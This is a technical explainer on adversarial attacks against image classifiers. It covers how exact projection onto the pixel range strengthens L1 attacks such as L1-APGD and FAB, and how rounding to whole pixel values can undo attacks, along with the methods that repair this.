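Croce and Hein derive the correct step by including the pixel range as a constraint. The attack takes the value with the largest gradient in absolute terms and moves it to the end of its range, in the direction that raises the loss. It then does the same with the next largest until the budget runs out, and the last value gets whatever remains. Suppose the gradient at our two pixels is (3, 2) and the budget is 0.5. The usual step puts all 0.5 on the first pixel, but clipping cuts this to 0.1, so the loss rises by about 0.3. The corrected step is (0.1, 0.4), which raises the loss by about 1.1.

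For a CIFAR-10-sized image with uniformly random pixel values, the corrected step changes 24.7 values on average at ε = 12. This is roughly 2ε because a random value has, on average, half the range left to move in. Real photographs are not uniformly random, so the number will vary from image to image.

Some earlier attacks spread their steps over more values for practical reasons. SLIDE, for example, changes the 1% of values with the largest gradients, whatever the image. The corrected step partly justifies this, but it also implies that the right number of values to change depends on the image and the gradient. When Croce and Hein tried five settings for SLIDE on 12 models, 1% was best for eight, 3% for three and 0.1% for one.

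### Croce and Hein's L1 attack

The attack built on this analysis, L1-APGD, sets its own step size (the A stands for "auto"). It uses the exact projection throughout, but it doesn't follow the corrected step literally, because changing 25 values at a time would be too slow for a run of 100 iterations. It starts by changing a fifth of all values in each step. At regular checkpoints, it resets that number to two-thirds of the number of values changed in the best image so far. By the end of a run, the steps change about 2ε values on average, although the code doesn't require this.

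The attack also starts with a budget larger than ε. It uses 3ε for the first 30% of the iterations, 2ε for the next 30%, and ε for the last 40%. Each time the budget shrinks, the attack projects its result onto the smaller allowed set and continues from there. The best images tend to lie on the edges of the L1 ball, which are hard to find from inside but easier to approach from a larger ball.

Croce and Hein included L1-APGD in an L1 version of AutoAttack, their standard ensemble of attacks with fixed settings. The ensemble runs L1-APGD with two different losses, an L1 version of the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, and the black-box Square Attack, which tries random square-shaped changes. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it.

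The original Square Attack builds a perturbation on the surface of the ball and clips it to the pixel range, which worked poorly in L1. The corrected version makes the candidate perturbation three times larger and then projects it exactly.

### What the corrected attack changed

Robust accuracy, the usual measure of robustness, is the percentage of test images that a model still labels correctly under attack. The table gives it for eight CIFAR-10 models at an L1 budget of 12, measured on 1,000 images. AVG and MSD are by Maini, Wong and Kolter, and the other models are named after the researchers who trained them. SLIDE and L1-APGD each ran once, for 100 iterations.

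| Model | Trained against | No attack | SLIDE | L1-APGD | L1 AutoAttack | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madaan | L∞, L2, L1 | 82.0 | 56.1 | 54.7 | 51.9 | 55.0 |
| AVG | L∞, L2, L1 | 84.6 | 53.8 | 50.4 | 46.8 | 54.0 |
| MSD | L∞, L2, L1 | 82.1 | 53.2 | 49.7 | 46.5 | 53.0 |
| Augustin | L2 | 91.1 | 48.8 | 37.1 | 31.0 | – |
| Rice | L2 | 89.1 | 32.3 | 27.1 | 24.0 | – |
| Carmon | L∞ | 90.3 | 19.7 | 13.1 | 8.3 | – |
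| Xu and Yang | L∞ | 83.8 | 18.2 | 10.9 | 7.6 | 59.6 |
| Xiao | L∞ | 79.4 | 33.3 | 41.4 | 16.9 | – |

L1-APGD lowered robust accuracy further than SLIDE did on seven of the eight models. Even with ten restarts, SLIDE left robust accuracy higher than a single run of L1-APGD did on 11 of the 12 models in the full comparison.

The exception both times is Xiao's model, whose defence makes gradients uninformative. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, cut that model's accuracy to 20.2%.

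The gap can't all be attributed to the pixel range, because L1-APGD also adapts its steps and starts with a larger budget. To separate these effects, Croce and Hein ran each attack with both projections, on Rice's model and on one of their own. The exact projection helped in almost every case. It helped L1-APGD a lot, but only slightly helped SLIDE and the attack by Maini, Wong and Kolter.

The originally reported figures also need care. The figure for Xu and Yang's model fell from a reported 59.6% to 7.6%, but SLIDE, with its approximate projection, had already brought it down to 18.2%, so most of the fall must have come from something other than the approximate projection in the original evaluation. For AVG and MSD, the reported figures are within a point of SLIDE's, so an attack of the older kind could account for the overestimate of about seven points.

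An attack that mishandles the pixel range misses some adversarial examples, and the images where it fails count as correctly classified, so the model looks more robust than it is. This effect is larger for some models than others, which distorts comparisons. Augustin's model is 4.4 points behind MSD under SLIDE, but 12.6 points behind under L1-APGD with the same number of iterations. Someone who saw only the SLIDE result might reasonably prefer Augustin's model for its much higher accuracy without an attack.

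Ignoring the range causes the opposite error. Arrays with values such as 1.4 then count as successful attacks, and the model looks less robust than it is against real images.

A weak attack can also undermine adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it to label the altered images correctly. When Croce and Hein trained a network against ten-step SLIDE, it stayed robust to that attack, but its accuracy under L1-APGD dropped close to zero partway through training. Training with ten-step L1-APGD avoided the collapse and produced a model with 60.3% robust accuracy under L1 AutoAttack, compared with 51.9% for the next best model. Croce and Hein don't have a firm explanation, but they suspect that SLIDE's perturbations all change a similar number of values, so the network learns to resist only perturbations of that kind.

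### Projecting onto a decision boundary

Minimum-norm attacks have no fixed ball to project onto, but the same difficulty appears when they aim for the model's decision boundary. The attack in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, usually called FAB, looks for the nearest valid point on a flat approximation of the boundary:

minimise ‖z − x‖ₚ over z, subject to ⟨w, z⟩ + b = 0 and z ∈ [0, 1]ᵈ

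where w and b describe the flat surface, and ⟨w, z⟩ is the sum of the products wᵢzᵢ. For L1, L2 and L∞, an algorithm based on sorting solves this exactly, again in time proportional to d log d. The older attack DeepFool instead finds the nearest point without regard to the range and then clips it.

In our two-pixel image, suppose the boundary lies where the two changes add up to 0.5. The nearest point in L2 is (0.25, 0.25), but clipping turns it into (0.1, 0.25), which is short of the boundary. DeepFool can reach the boundary in later steps, but each step needs new gradients. FAB goes directly to (0.1, 0.4). With the pixel range included, the distance to the boundary is 0.412 rather than the 0.354 given by the flat approximation alone, so this image is slightly harder to attack.

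Sometimes no valid image lies on the flat surface. If the changes had to add up to 0.7, our two pixels could not reach it, because together they can rise by only 0.6. FAB then moves every value that affects the approximation to whichever end of the range brings the image closer to the surface, which here gives (1, 1). It continues from there with a new approximation.

FAB makes two of these projections at each iteration, one from the current image and one from the original, and takes a weighted average to keep the perturbation small. The average of two valid points on a flat surface is also a valid point on that surface. The attack then steps slightly past the surface to make sure the label changes, and uses ordinary clipping after this step. Whenever the label changes, the attack moves a tenth of the way back towards the original and continues from there.

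Handling the pixel range exactly doesn't by itself make an attack strong. In the L1 comparison above, a single 100-iteration run of FAB left AVG with 61.8% robust accuracy, compared with 53.8% under SLIDE. FAB alone would therefore rank AVG above Madaan's model (56.8%), whereas L1 AutoAttack ranks AVG five points below that model.

### Counting pixels

With an L0 budget, only the pixel range limits the size of each change. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing at most k of them produces a perturbation with an L1 size of at most k. For this reason, *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* treats L1 robustness as the harder requirement at the same ε. This argument depends on the pixel range, because without it a change to a single value could have an L1 size greater than k.

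The exact projection is simple here too, if the range limit is applied first. In *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, Croce and Hein clip every pixel to its range, then calculate how much closer each pixel's clipped value is to the proposed image than its original value is. They keep the k pixels with the largest differences and reset the rest to their original values.

Picking the largest proposed changes can select the wrong pixels. Suppose only one pixel may change, and the proposed changes to pixel values (0.9, 0.5) are (+0.8, +0.45). The first change is larger, but clipping would reduce it to 0.1. Moving the first pixel would reduce the squared distance to the proposal by 0.8² − 0.7² = 0.15, while moving the second would reduce it by 0.45² ≈ 0.20, so the exact projection keeps the second change. The same procedure handles a cap on the size of each change, with the narrower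 L∞ interval in place of the full pixel range.

For each pixel of a colour image, the black-box attack CornerSearch tries the eight combinations in which red, green and blue are each at an end of the range, 0 or 1. It then combines the most effective single-pixel changes. On CIFAR-10 it succeeded on 99.6% of images and changed a median of two pixels, compared with 12 for SparseFool, an attack that uses gradients and measures size in L1.

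### L1 evaluation in 2025 and 2026

Exact projection is now part of the main L1 attacks, but researchers don't test L1 robustness consistently. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) note that available benchmarks leave out sparse perturbations, the kind that L0 and L1 attacks produce. *Generalist++* (2025) evaluates robustness to multiple norms using AutoAttack only in L∞ and L2. *S2O* (2026) includes L1 AutoAttack, with the same budget of 12 that Croce and Hein used.

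*Auto-ART* (2026), an automated testing framework, uses EAD for L1 attacks at budgets from 1 to 10. EAD keeps pixel values within the allowed range, but Croce and Hein's results suggest that relying on it alone is risky. At a budget of 12, Carmon's model kept 26.2% robust accuracy against EAD, even with 9,000 iterations per image, but only 8.3% against L1 AutoAttack.

L1 AutoAttack is now the baseline that researchers try to beat with newer methods. Scionis and colleagues combine several minimum-norm attacks and divide a fixed number of queries among them. Their L1 ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack on eight of 13 defended models with 4,000 queries, and on all 13 with 12,000.

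*How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) reports the most detailed recent test of how attacks enforce constraints. It adds a cap on the change to any one value, in addition to the L1 budget and the pixel range. The cap and the range combine into one interval per value, so the exact projection has the same form as Croce and Hein's.

With a cap of 16 levels on a CIFAR-10 model, L1-APGD succeeded on 92.2% of images when it projected at every step and 46.7% when the finished perturbation was clipped. For FMN, a minimum-norm attack, the figures were 91.9% and 3.8%. Clipping to the pixel range alone would normally lower the success rate far less, because the cap is much tighter than the range. In both cases, the rate falls because clipping removes part of the perturbation after the attack can no longer compensate elsewhere in the image.

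Shirian and colleagues also found that an exact projection doesn't guarantee a thorough search. On a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, L1-APGD succeeded on 63.5% of images without the cap and 78.75% with a cap of 32 levels. Every image allowed under the cap is also allowed without it, so the uncapped attack must have missed adversarial examples.

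## Why rounding to whole pixel values can undo an attack

Saving a picture rounds each pixel value to the nearest whole level, even if the attack kept every value in range. Rounding moves a value by at most half a level, or about 0.002 on the 0 to 1 scale. This is too small to see, but it can undo an attack. In *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019) ran the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack on 100 photographs. It succeeded on all 100 before rounding and on only 10 afterwards.

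Some researchers distinguish a real adversarial example, which fools the network as an array of real numbers, from an integer adversarial example, which still fools it as an image stored with whole-number pixel values. Users of attack software had run into this difference and asked on GitHub why their adversarial examples stopped working once saved.

Most papers have reported attack success only for real-valued arrays. In *What if Adversarial Samples were Digital Images?*, Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020) reviewed 25 papers on adversarial attacks from two 2019 computer vision conferences and found that 88% proposed attacks whose outputs were not digital images.

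Some researchers defend the use of fractional pixel values. The organisers of a 2017 competition on attacks and defences assumed that an attacker could choose the exact 32-bit fractions that enter the model. Bonnet and colleagues object that attackers have such access only to their own copy of a model, and must send a file to fool anyone else's. They add that an attacker who could inject arbitrary numbers would have no reason to stay between 0 and 1, and that a system could block most attacks by checking whether its inputs match whole-number pixel values. Their objection seems right for any service that accepts image files. Fractional values do no harm if a researcher only wants to measure how far an image is from the point where the network changes its answer.

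Rounding can undo an attack in two ways. It erases changes smaller than half a pixel level, and it introduces small errors that may be enough to stop an image that only just fools the model from fooling it.

### Changes too small to store

The original pixel values are whole numbers, so rounding the altered image amounts to rounding the changes:

round(x + u) = x + round(u)

Saving an attacked image with whole-number pixel values rounds the perturbation at each pixel to the nearest level. A change of 0.4 levels disappears, and a change of 0.6 becomes a full level. If no change reaches half a level, the saved image is identical to the original.

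Bonnet and colleagues calculate what rounding does to the length of a perturbation. Let ρ be its L2 length in levels and n the number of values in the image. When the changes are large, the rounding error q on each value is equally likely to be anywhere between −½ and ½. Its average is zero and the average of its square is 1/12. The squared change after rounding is

(u + q)² = u² + q² + 2uq

and the last term averages out to zero, because the error has nothing to do with the size of the change. Adding up all n values gives

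expected squared length after rounding = ρ² + n/12

For an Inception v3 input, n/12 is about 22,350, so the rounding error is about 150 levels long, or 0.59 on the 0 to 1 scale. That is more than half of 0.96, the mean length of Carlini and Wagner's L2 perturbations on the same network.

The formula fails for small changes because the rounding error then depends on the change. For example, a change of 0.3 always rounds to 0, so its error is exactly −0.3. Bonnet and colleagues handle this case by treating the perturbation as a vector of length ρ in a random direction and calculating how often the change to a single value exceeds ½, 1½ and so on. They find that rounding shortens the perturbation when ρ²/n is below about 0.08, which is a root-mean-square change of less than about 0.28 levels. For an Inception input, that is an L2 length of about 0.57.

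The table shows their model's results for an image of that size, assuming the changes follow a bell curve. The last column shows how far the rounded perturbation still extends in the original direction, as a fraction of the original length.

| Typical change before rounding (levels) | Values that still differ from the original | Typical change after rounding (levels) | Distance kept in the original direction |
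|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | almost none | 0 | 0% |
| 0.2 | 1.2% | 0.11 | 18% |
| 0.3 | 9.6% | 0.31 | 66% |
| 0.4 | 21% | 0.46 | 92% |
| 0.5 | 32% | 0.57 | 99% |
| 1 | 62% | 1.04 | 100% |

At 0.3 levels, rounding hardly changes the perturbation's length but removes a third of its movement in the original direction. Rounding resets nine values in ten to the original and changes the others by a full level, so much of the remaining length points in other directions. If the perturbation follows the gradient, as the best L2 step does on a locally linear model, the loss also rises by only two-thirds as much as it would without rounding. An attack can therefore fail even when ρ²/n is somewhat above 0.08.

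The model assumes that the perturbation has a random direction. Real perturbations tend to concentrate on some parts of a picture, so more of their values may exceed half a level than the table suggests.

The fast gradient sign method is easier to analyse because it changes every value by the same amount, ε. Rounding cancels the whole perturbation if ε is below half a level. If ε is between half a level and one level, rounding makes every change a full level, so a change of 0.6 levels grows by two-thirds. Bonnet and colleagues confirmed this on ResNet-18, a network for photographs. With rounding, the method fooled the network on almost no images until the change reached a full level, and then on almost all of them. The few exceptions came from clipping at the ends of the pixel range, which made some perturbations slightly smaller.

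They also tested the iterated sign method, an L2 version of PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack on ResNet-18. All three found smaller perturbations than the one-step method, and simple rounding undid all three. An attack that needs less distortion looks stronger on real-valued arrays, but rounding is more likely to undo it when someone saves the image.

### Stopping just past the boundary

Rounding can also undo much larger changes. A minimum-norm attack shrinks the perturbation as far as it can, so it ends very close to the model's decision boundary, where two labels have equal scores.

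Suppose a model changes its label when the changes to two pixels add up to at least 4.6 levels. The smallest L2 perturbation that achieves this is (2.3, 2.3). Rounding turns it into (2, 2), which adds up to only 4, so the original label returns even though neither change was rounded to zero. If the boundary were at 5.4 instead, the smallest perturbation would be (2.7, 2.7). Rounding would turn it into (3, 3), which adds up to 6, and the saved image would still fool the model. Whether an attack that only just reaches the boundary survives rounding is therefore partly a matter of luck.

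Bonnet and colleagues illustrate the difference between the two causes with four pictures. They attacked each one with L2 PGD on an ordinary ResNet-50 and on an adversarially trained version, then saved the results as PNG files.

| Picture | Ordinary network: typical change in the saved file | Still fooled? | Adversarially trained network: typical change in the saved file | Still fooled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
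| Street sign | 0.23 levels | no | 7.16 levels | no |
| Baseball | 0.31 levels | no | 9.84 levels | no |
| Zebra | 0.33 levels | no | 9.09 levels | yes |
| School bus | 0.33 levels | no | 12.06 levels | no |

On the ordinary network, the changes were small enough for rounding to erase most of them. On the adversarially trained network, typical changes of 7 to 12 levels remained in the files and three of the four attacks still failed, so erasure doesn't explain those failures. A more likely cause is that Bonnet and colleagues had searched for the smallest PGD perturbation that worked on each image, which left the results very close to the decision boundary. Choosing more carefully which values to round up or down kept all four attacks working, with slightly less distortion, so adversarial examples with whole pixel values did exist nearby.

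Bonnet and colleagues chose their four pictures as some of the worst cases of visible distortion, so they can't be used to estimate a failure rate. Bu and colleagues provide stronger evidence in their appendix, from the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack on MNIST digits. With nine rounds of search for the constant c, which balances the label against the perturbation size, 22.89% of the attacks survived rounding. With three rounds and a larger starting value for c, 60% survived. The perturbations were almost the same size in both tests, with mean squared errors of 0.00457 and 0.00454 (a typical change of about 17 levels), so their size can't explain the difference. The longer search probably left the images closer to the decision boundary.

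A similar effect appeared with different software. The original code for the iterated sign method changes pixels by whole levels, and rounding did not affect its results. Foolbox, a library of attacks, uses the same method but by default then runs a binary search between the original image and the adversarial one to find the point where the label changes. With this search on and all other settings the same, rounding undid 90% of the successful attacks. The search makes the changes smaller and fractional, and it also brings the image close to the decision boundary, so both may have contributed.

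The Boundary Attack, a black-box method that uses only the model's chosen label, is a third example. It starts from an image that the model already labels wrongly and moves towards the original picture while keeping the label wrong. After 1,000 iterations, the typical change was about 4.8 levels and 51% of the attacks survived rounding. After 5,000 iterations, the typical change was about 1.1 levels and 28% survived. Almost half of the attacks failed in the shorter run, even though changes of nearly five levels are far too large for rounding to remove.

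Raising κ, the margin by which the wrong label must lead, can keep the Carlini-Wagner attack's images away from the boundary. When Bu and colleagues tested the attack on Inception v3, 10% of images fooled the network after rounding, and increasing κ raised that share to 99%. The typical change doubled, from 0.31 levels to 0.62. This test doesn't separate the two causes, because a higher κ both moves the image further past the boundary and lifts more of the changes above half a level.

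Larger perturbations barely helped DeepFool's attacks survive rounding. DeepFool has a setting that stretches the perturbation to push it past the boundary. Raising this factor from 1.02 to 2 increased the typical change by 65%, but the share of attacks that survived rounding rose only from 23% to 24%. Bu and colleagues do not explain why. One possibility is that DeepFool applies the stretch before it checks the label, so it can stop earlier and still end up just past the boundary. This fits with the typical change growing by less than the stretch factor.

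### Twenty tools before and after rounding

Bu and colleagues first analysed 35 published methods without running them. Of these, 25 were for testing or attacking models and 10 were for verification, which tries to prove that no adversarial example exists. They concluded that rounding could affect 29 of the 35, and that 23 of those had no setting that would easily prevent it. They then ran 20 tools whose code was public.

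They used the original developers' code with its default settings, and the models supplied with each tool if there were any. For ImageNet, they picked 100 classes at random and took one image from each, choosing only images that four standard networks all labelled correctly. They counted how many images fooled the model as real-valued arrays, converted the arrays to integers with each tool's own method, and counted again.

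The table gives results for 13 attack and testing tools. All used ImageNet except the fast gradient sign method, which Bu and colleagues ran on 10,000 MNIST images.

| Attack | How it searches | Model | Success before rounding | Success after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated sign method | small sign steps | Inception v3 | 100% | 100% |
| Iterated sign method with momentum | sign steps that build on earlier ones | Inception v3 | 100% | 100% |
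| Fast gradient sign method | one sign step | LeNet-1 | 98.61% | 98.58% |
| JSMA | changes a few influential pixels | VGG19 | 96% | 96% |
| GenAttack | genetic algorithm, black-box | Inception v3 | 100% | 91% |
| L-BFGS | solver that accepts bounds | Inception v3 | 100% | 77% |
| NES-PGD | PGD with gradients estimated from queries | Inception v3 | 100% | 53% |
| DeepXplore | looks for inputs on which models disagree | ResNet-50, VGG16 and VGG19 | 65% | 28% |
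| Boundary Attack | moves towards the original picture, black-box | VGG19 | 100% | 28% |
| DeepFool | steps towards an approximate boundary | ResNet-34 | 100% | 23% |
| Bandits | version of NES-PGD that aims to use fewer queries | Inception v3 | 94% | 11% |
| Carlini-Wagner L2 | minimises size and a label penalty | Inception v3 | 100% | 10% |
| ZOO | Carlini-Wagner with estimated gradients | Inception v3 | 58% | 6% |

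A fourteenth testing tool, DeepConcolic, succeeded on only 2% of its images with or without rounding. The other six tools were verifiers, and rounding affected four of them. Overall, rounding reduced the number of successes for 14 of the 20 tools, and eight of these lost more than half.

The attacks at the top of the table mostly change pixels in steps of whole levels. The fast gradient sign method has a tiny loss because its default ε of 0.3 equals 76.5 levels. With ε set to 76/255, the loss disappeared.

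Many attacks at the bottom of the table look for the smallest perturbation they can find, but perturbation size alone does not explain the order. In the GenAttack runs, typical changes were about 10 levels, and 91% of the images were still adversarial after rounding. For NES-PGD, the figures were about 8 levels and 53%. Bandits made the largest changes of the three, about 12 levels, yet only 11% of its images were still adversarial.

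A typical rounding error is 0.29 levels, about 40 times smaller than the changes Bandits made, so its result is surprising. This may be because black-box attacks usually stop at the first success to save queries, which can leave an image close to the decision boundary. Bu and colleagues did not measure how close the images were.

The same study also compares the attacks more fairly, by running them all on the same 100 images and the same network, Inception v3. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce a particular one, which here was the class the network ranked eleventh most likely. Each cell gives success before and after rounding.

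| Attack | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Iterated sign method | 100% → 100% | 99% → 99% |
| GenAttack | 100% → 93% | 100% → 84% |
| NES-PGD | 100% → 77% | 100% → 47% |
| Carlini-Wagner L∞ | 100% → 68% | 100% → 24% |
| AutoZOOM | 100% → 57% | 95% → 43% |

AutoZOOM, a faster relative of ZOO, had an L2 limit that was looser than the L∞ limit of 10 levels set for the other attacks. For every attack except the iterated sign method, rounding reduced the success of the targeted version more than that of the untargeted one. This is partly because a rounded image with a wrong label other than the target counts as a failure only for a targeted attack.

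This matters for the larger table, where Bu and colleagues ran targeted attacks whenever a tool supported them. The Carlini-Wagner figure of 10% is the share of images that still had the chosen label. The model may also have mislabelled some of the other 90%.

With 100 images, a measured rate of 10% is compatible with a true rate of about 5% to 18%, and the difference between DeepFool's 23% and the Boundary Attack's 28% could easily be chance. The tools attacked different models, so the larger table can't be used to rank them, and Bu and colleagues acknowledge that comparisons between tools may be unfair. Default settings also matter a great deal, as the jump from 10% to 99% with a higher κ shows. The study is good evidence that success on real-valued arrays can greatly overstate success on storable images, but it doesn't provide a fixed correction for other papers' results.

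### The preprint and the journal version

The results for the 20 tools are the same in the 2019 preprint and the later journal version, *Taking Care of the Discretization Problem* by Bu, Zhao and colleagues, but some of the analysis differs.

The preprint counts 29 affected methods throughout. In the journal version, Bu and colleagues moved one verification method to the group that already works with integers, which leaves 28, but they still give 29 in the abstract and several other places. The change does not affect the experiments.

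The versions also disagree on how numbers are rounded. The journal version says the default is to round each number down to an integer. This would erase a change of +0.9 and turn a change of −0.1 into a change of −1, so errors could approach one level. But the preprint's appendix reports maximum errors of about 0.5 for nearly all the attacks it examines, as rounding to the nearest integer would produce. The journal's wording is therefore probably a mistake, at least for those attacks. If some tools did round down, part of their loss would come from the conversion method, and a better method would reduce it.

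The journal version adds a test in which the gradient determines whether each value is rounded up or down. This raised the success rate of the Carlini-Wagner attack from 10% to 82% and that of L-BFGS from 77% to 97%, but DeepFool's only from 23% to 36%. Only the preprint gives details of the tests with other settings, including κ and DeepFool's stretch factor.

### Carlini and Wagner's view of rounding

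Carlini and Wagner's method had the worst result among the white-box attacks, with its success rate falling from 100% to 10% after rounding. Carlini and Wagner had already considered the problem and wrote that rounding would "slightly degrade the quality of the adversarial example". Bu and colleagues quote this sentence and contrast it with their own findings.

The two accounts are easier to reconcile once we know which version of the attack each describes. Carlini and Wagner's full method repairs the rounded image with a greedy search over whole pixel values. Bu and colleagues obtained a version with this step from Carlini and tested it on MNIST. With the default settings for c, the step raised the success rate after rounding from 22.89% to 99.67%. The mean squared error rose from 0.00457 to 0.00460, so "slightly" is a fair description of the increase in distortion.

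The version with the repair step worked only on MNIST, so the 10% figure for ImageNet comes from code without that step. Bu and colleagues also say that the method in Carlini and Wagner's paper converts its images to integers before checking whether the attack succeeds. If the published success rates include that conversion, the 10% figure doesn't contradict them. The figure shows what could happen to someone who downloaded the code, ran it on photographs with the default settings and saved the results.

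Carlini and Wagner also report fooling Inception v3 by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel. Flipping that bit changes a value by one level, so an ordinary image file can store the result. Tiny perturbations can therefore still fool a model after the image is saved. The attacks that failed after rounding had searched among fractional values, and rounding changed their results to nearby images that the search had not tested.

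## Building attacks from whole pixel values

Saving an image doesn't change its pixel values if they are already whole numbers. Some attacks keep the values whole by changing them in steps of whole levels. Others round the image after the search and correct the errors this causes, round at every iteration, or search only among whole numbers. These methods differ in how much they enlarge the perturbation, how much computation they need and whether they need gradients.

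### Steps of whole levels

The iterated sign method never produces fractional pixel values when each step is one level and the budget is a whole number of levels. Every image the attack tests, including the one that fools the model, can therefore be saved to a file without rounding.

This method was the only one of the 35 that Bu and colleagues analysed to be formulated in whole-number pixel values. The version with momentum can also use whole numbers, because it takes the sign of its accumulated gradient before each step. JSMA produces whole numbers by setting the pixels it changes to 0 or 255.

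Whole-number steps need no extra computation, but they are coarse. A sign step changes nearly every pixel value, so even a one-level step on an Inception v3 input has about twice the L2 norm of Carlini and Wagner's average perturbation.

A small budget also leaves few choices. If ε is three levels, each pixel value has seven possible whole-number changes, from −3 to +3, and can reach its limit in three one-level steps. *Dithering Defense* (2026), which tests attacks on large vision models, uses this budget with 50 steps of 0.24 levels. Smaller steps let the attack follow the gradient more closely, but they produce fractional values along the way.

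PGD usually starts from a random point near the original image, and the fractions in that starting point persist even if every later step is a whole number of levels. The code could avoid this by drawing whole-number random offsets. L2 attacks are harder to adapt because they move each pixel in proportion to its gradient entry, so no single step size makes all the changes whole, and the attack has to round at some point.

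### Repairing one pixel at a time

If an adversarial image no longer works after its pixel values are rounded to whole numbers, Carlini and Wagner repair it with a greedy search that changes one pixel value at a time. They report that this search never failed for any of their attacks.

In the earlier two-pixel example, where the changes had to add up to at least 4.6 levels, rounding turned (2.3, 2.3) into (2, 2). Raising either pixel by one level brings the total to 5, so the saved image fools the model. The perturbation is then 3.61 levels long, 11% more than the 3.25 before rounding. In a real image, one extra level at one pixel adds far less to the total length.

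Bu and colleagues tried the greedy search on 200 MNIST digits, with changes of up to 64 levels. After plain rounding, 88% of untargeted and 75% of targeted Carlini-Wagner attacks still worked, compared with all of them when the greedy search was used.

The search's main drawback is the amount of computation it needs. It uses the network's gradients frequently, so Bu and colleagues consider it hard to build into a black-box attack. It is also likely to be slow on large photographs if it has to correct thousands of pixels one by one.

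### Rounding every pixel up or down

Bonnet and colleagues decide how to round all the pixels together. Their quantiser, which turns fractional values into whole ones, works on the output of any attack but needs the model's gradient.

Let u be the change that the attack makes to one pixel value, in levels. The quantiser can round it down to ⌊u⌋ or up to ⌈u⌉, the nearest whole numbers below and above. An image with n fractional changes therefore has 2ⁿ possible roundings, far too many to try. The quantiser chooses among them by minimising

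distortion + λ · lead

The distortion is the sum of the squared changes after rounding. The lead is the probability the model gives the correct label minus the probability it gives the strongest wrong label, which the quantiser identifies before rounding. If the lead is below zero, the image fools the model. The weight λ sets how much a lower lead matters relative to a smaller distortion.

The lead depends on all the pixels at once, so Bonnet and colleagues use a linear approximation to separate them. If q is the rounding error at one pixel value and g is the gradient of the lead there, rounding that value changes the lead by about g · q. Each value then has its own cost:

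(u + q)² + λ · g · q

The quantiser calculates this quantity for both options and picks the option that makes it smaller. Subtracting one quantity from the other shows that the quantiser rounds up if 1 − 2⌈u⌉ ≥ λg and down otherwise.

When λ = 100 and the change is 0.3 levels, rounding up to 1 gives an error of +0.7 and rounding down to 0 gives an error of −0.3.

| Gradient g | Cost of rounding up | Cost of rounding down | Change after rounding |
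|---|---|---|---|
| −0.02 | 1 − 1.4 = −0.4 | 0 + 0.6 = 0.6 | 1 |
| −0.005 | 1 − 0.35 = 0.65 | 0 + 0.15 = 0.15 | 0 |

Ordinary rounding would give 0 in both cases. The quantiser rounds up when the gradient is −0.02 because the drop in the lead outweighs the extra distortion, but the drop from the weaker gradient is too small to justify rounding up.

When λ is zero, every value rounds towards the original, so a perturbation whose changes are all smaller than one level disappears. When λ is very large, only the sign of the gradient matters, and every value rounds in whichever direction lowers the lead.

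For about a quarter of the values, λ makes no difference, because the same choice reduces both the distortion and the lead. Each of the others switches from rounding towards the original to rounding away from it when λ passes the ratio

r = (1 − 2⌈u⌉) / g

In the example, the ratio is 50 for the gradient of −0.02 and 200 for the gradient of −0.005. Since λ = 100 lies between them, only the first value has switched. Switching the values with the lowest ratios lowers the lead most per unit of distortion.

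The quantiser searches for the smallest λ that yields an image that fools the network, so that it adds no more distortion than necessary. It computes one gradient, calculates the ratios and sorts them. It then rounds the image using the middle ratio as λ and runs the result through the network. If the rounded image fools the network, the search continues among the smaller ratios, and otherwise among the larger ones.

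For an Inception-sized image, about 200,000 values depend on λ. Each test halves the number of candidates, so 18 forward passes are enough, and Bonnet and colleagues never needed more. They estimate that a gradient takes about as much computation as two forward passes. By that estimate, using the quantiser once takes at most about as much computation as ten gradients.

They use the linear approximation only to choose and rank the roundings, and run the network to check whether an image works. Predicting the lead from the approximation would have avoided these forward passes, but the approximation was often poor on ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. It was much better on an adversarially trained ResNet-50, perhaps because that network's gradients are small.

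The binary search also assumes that if one λ works, every larger λ works too. This may not be true when the linear approximation is poor, so the search may miss the smallest λ that works.

### What the quantiser preserved

Bonnet and colleagues tested the quantiser on 1,000 ImageNet images. For each attack, they recorded the share of images that fooled the network at each amount of distortion. They measured distortion by the root-mean-square change in levels, the "typical change" of the previous section.

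They first used the fast gradient sign method on ResNet-18 with steps smaller than one level, so each value had to either return to the original or move a full level. With a very large λ, the typical change was about 0.7 levels, which means roughly half the values returned to the original. In this setting, the quantiser resets a value only when the gradient at the attacked image points the opposite way from the attack's step. The gradient had therefore reversed for about half the values after a step of less than one level, which helps explain why the linear approximation was poor.

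With the best λ for each image, the sign method did as well as it had without rounding, and at a typical change of 0.4 levels its success rate was about ten percentage points higher. The quantiser uses a second gradient, so it can undo some changes that did not help.

For the iterated sign method, L2 PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack, the quantiser restored almost all the performance lost to plain rounding. Without rounding, the Carlini-Wagner attack was best, followed by L2 PGD, the iterated sign method and the one-step method. The order was the same with the quantiser, but the gaps were tiny. Most of the stronger attacks' advantage on this network therefore came from differences that an 8-bit image can't store.

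The quantiser had to round few values away from the original to keep L2 PGD's images adversarial. Excluding values where rounding to lower the lead also reduced the distortion, it rounded 4.5% of values to lower the lead on ResNet-18, 3.7% on ResNet-50 and 16.7% on the adversarially trained ResNet-50.

For the four example pictures from the previous section, the quantiser kept all four attacks working on the ordinary ResNet-50, with typical changes of 0.32 to 0.51 levels. These changes were 27% to 65% larger than those left by plain rounding, but still invisible. On the adversarially trained network, the quantiser produced 2% to 3% less distortion than plain rounding, because it could round most values towards the original and still fool the network.

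These comparisons allowed each attack as many iterations as it needed. Bonnet and colleagues then limited every attack to 100 gradients, which they divided as follows:

| Attack | How it used 100 gradients |
|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 100 step sizes, from 0.15 to 15 levels |
| Iterated sign method | 5 settings of 20 steps |
| L2 PGD | 2 step sizes, each with 5 budgets of 10 steps |
| Carlini-Wagner L2 | 5 values of the constant c, with 20 Adam steps each |
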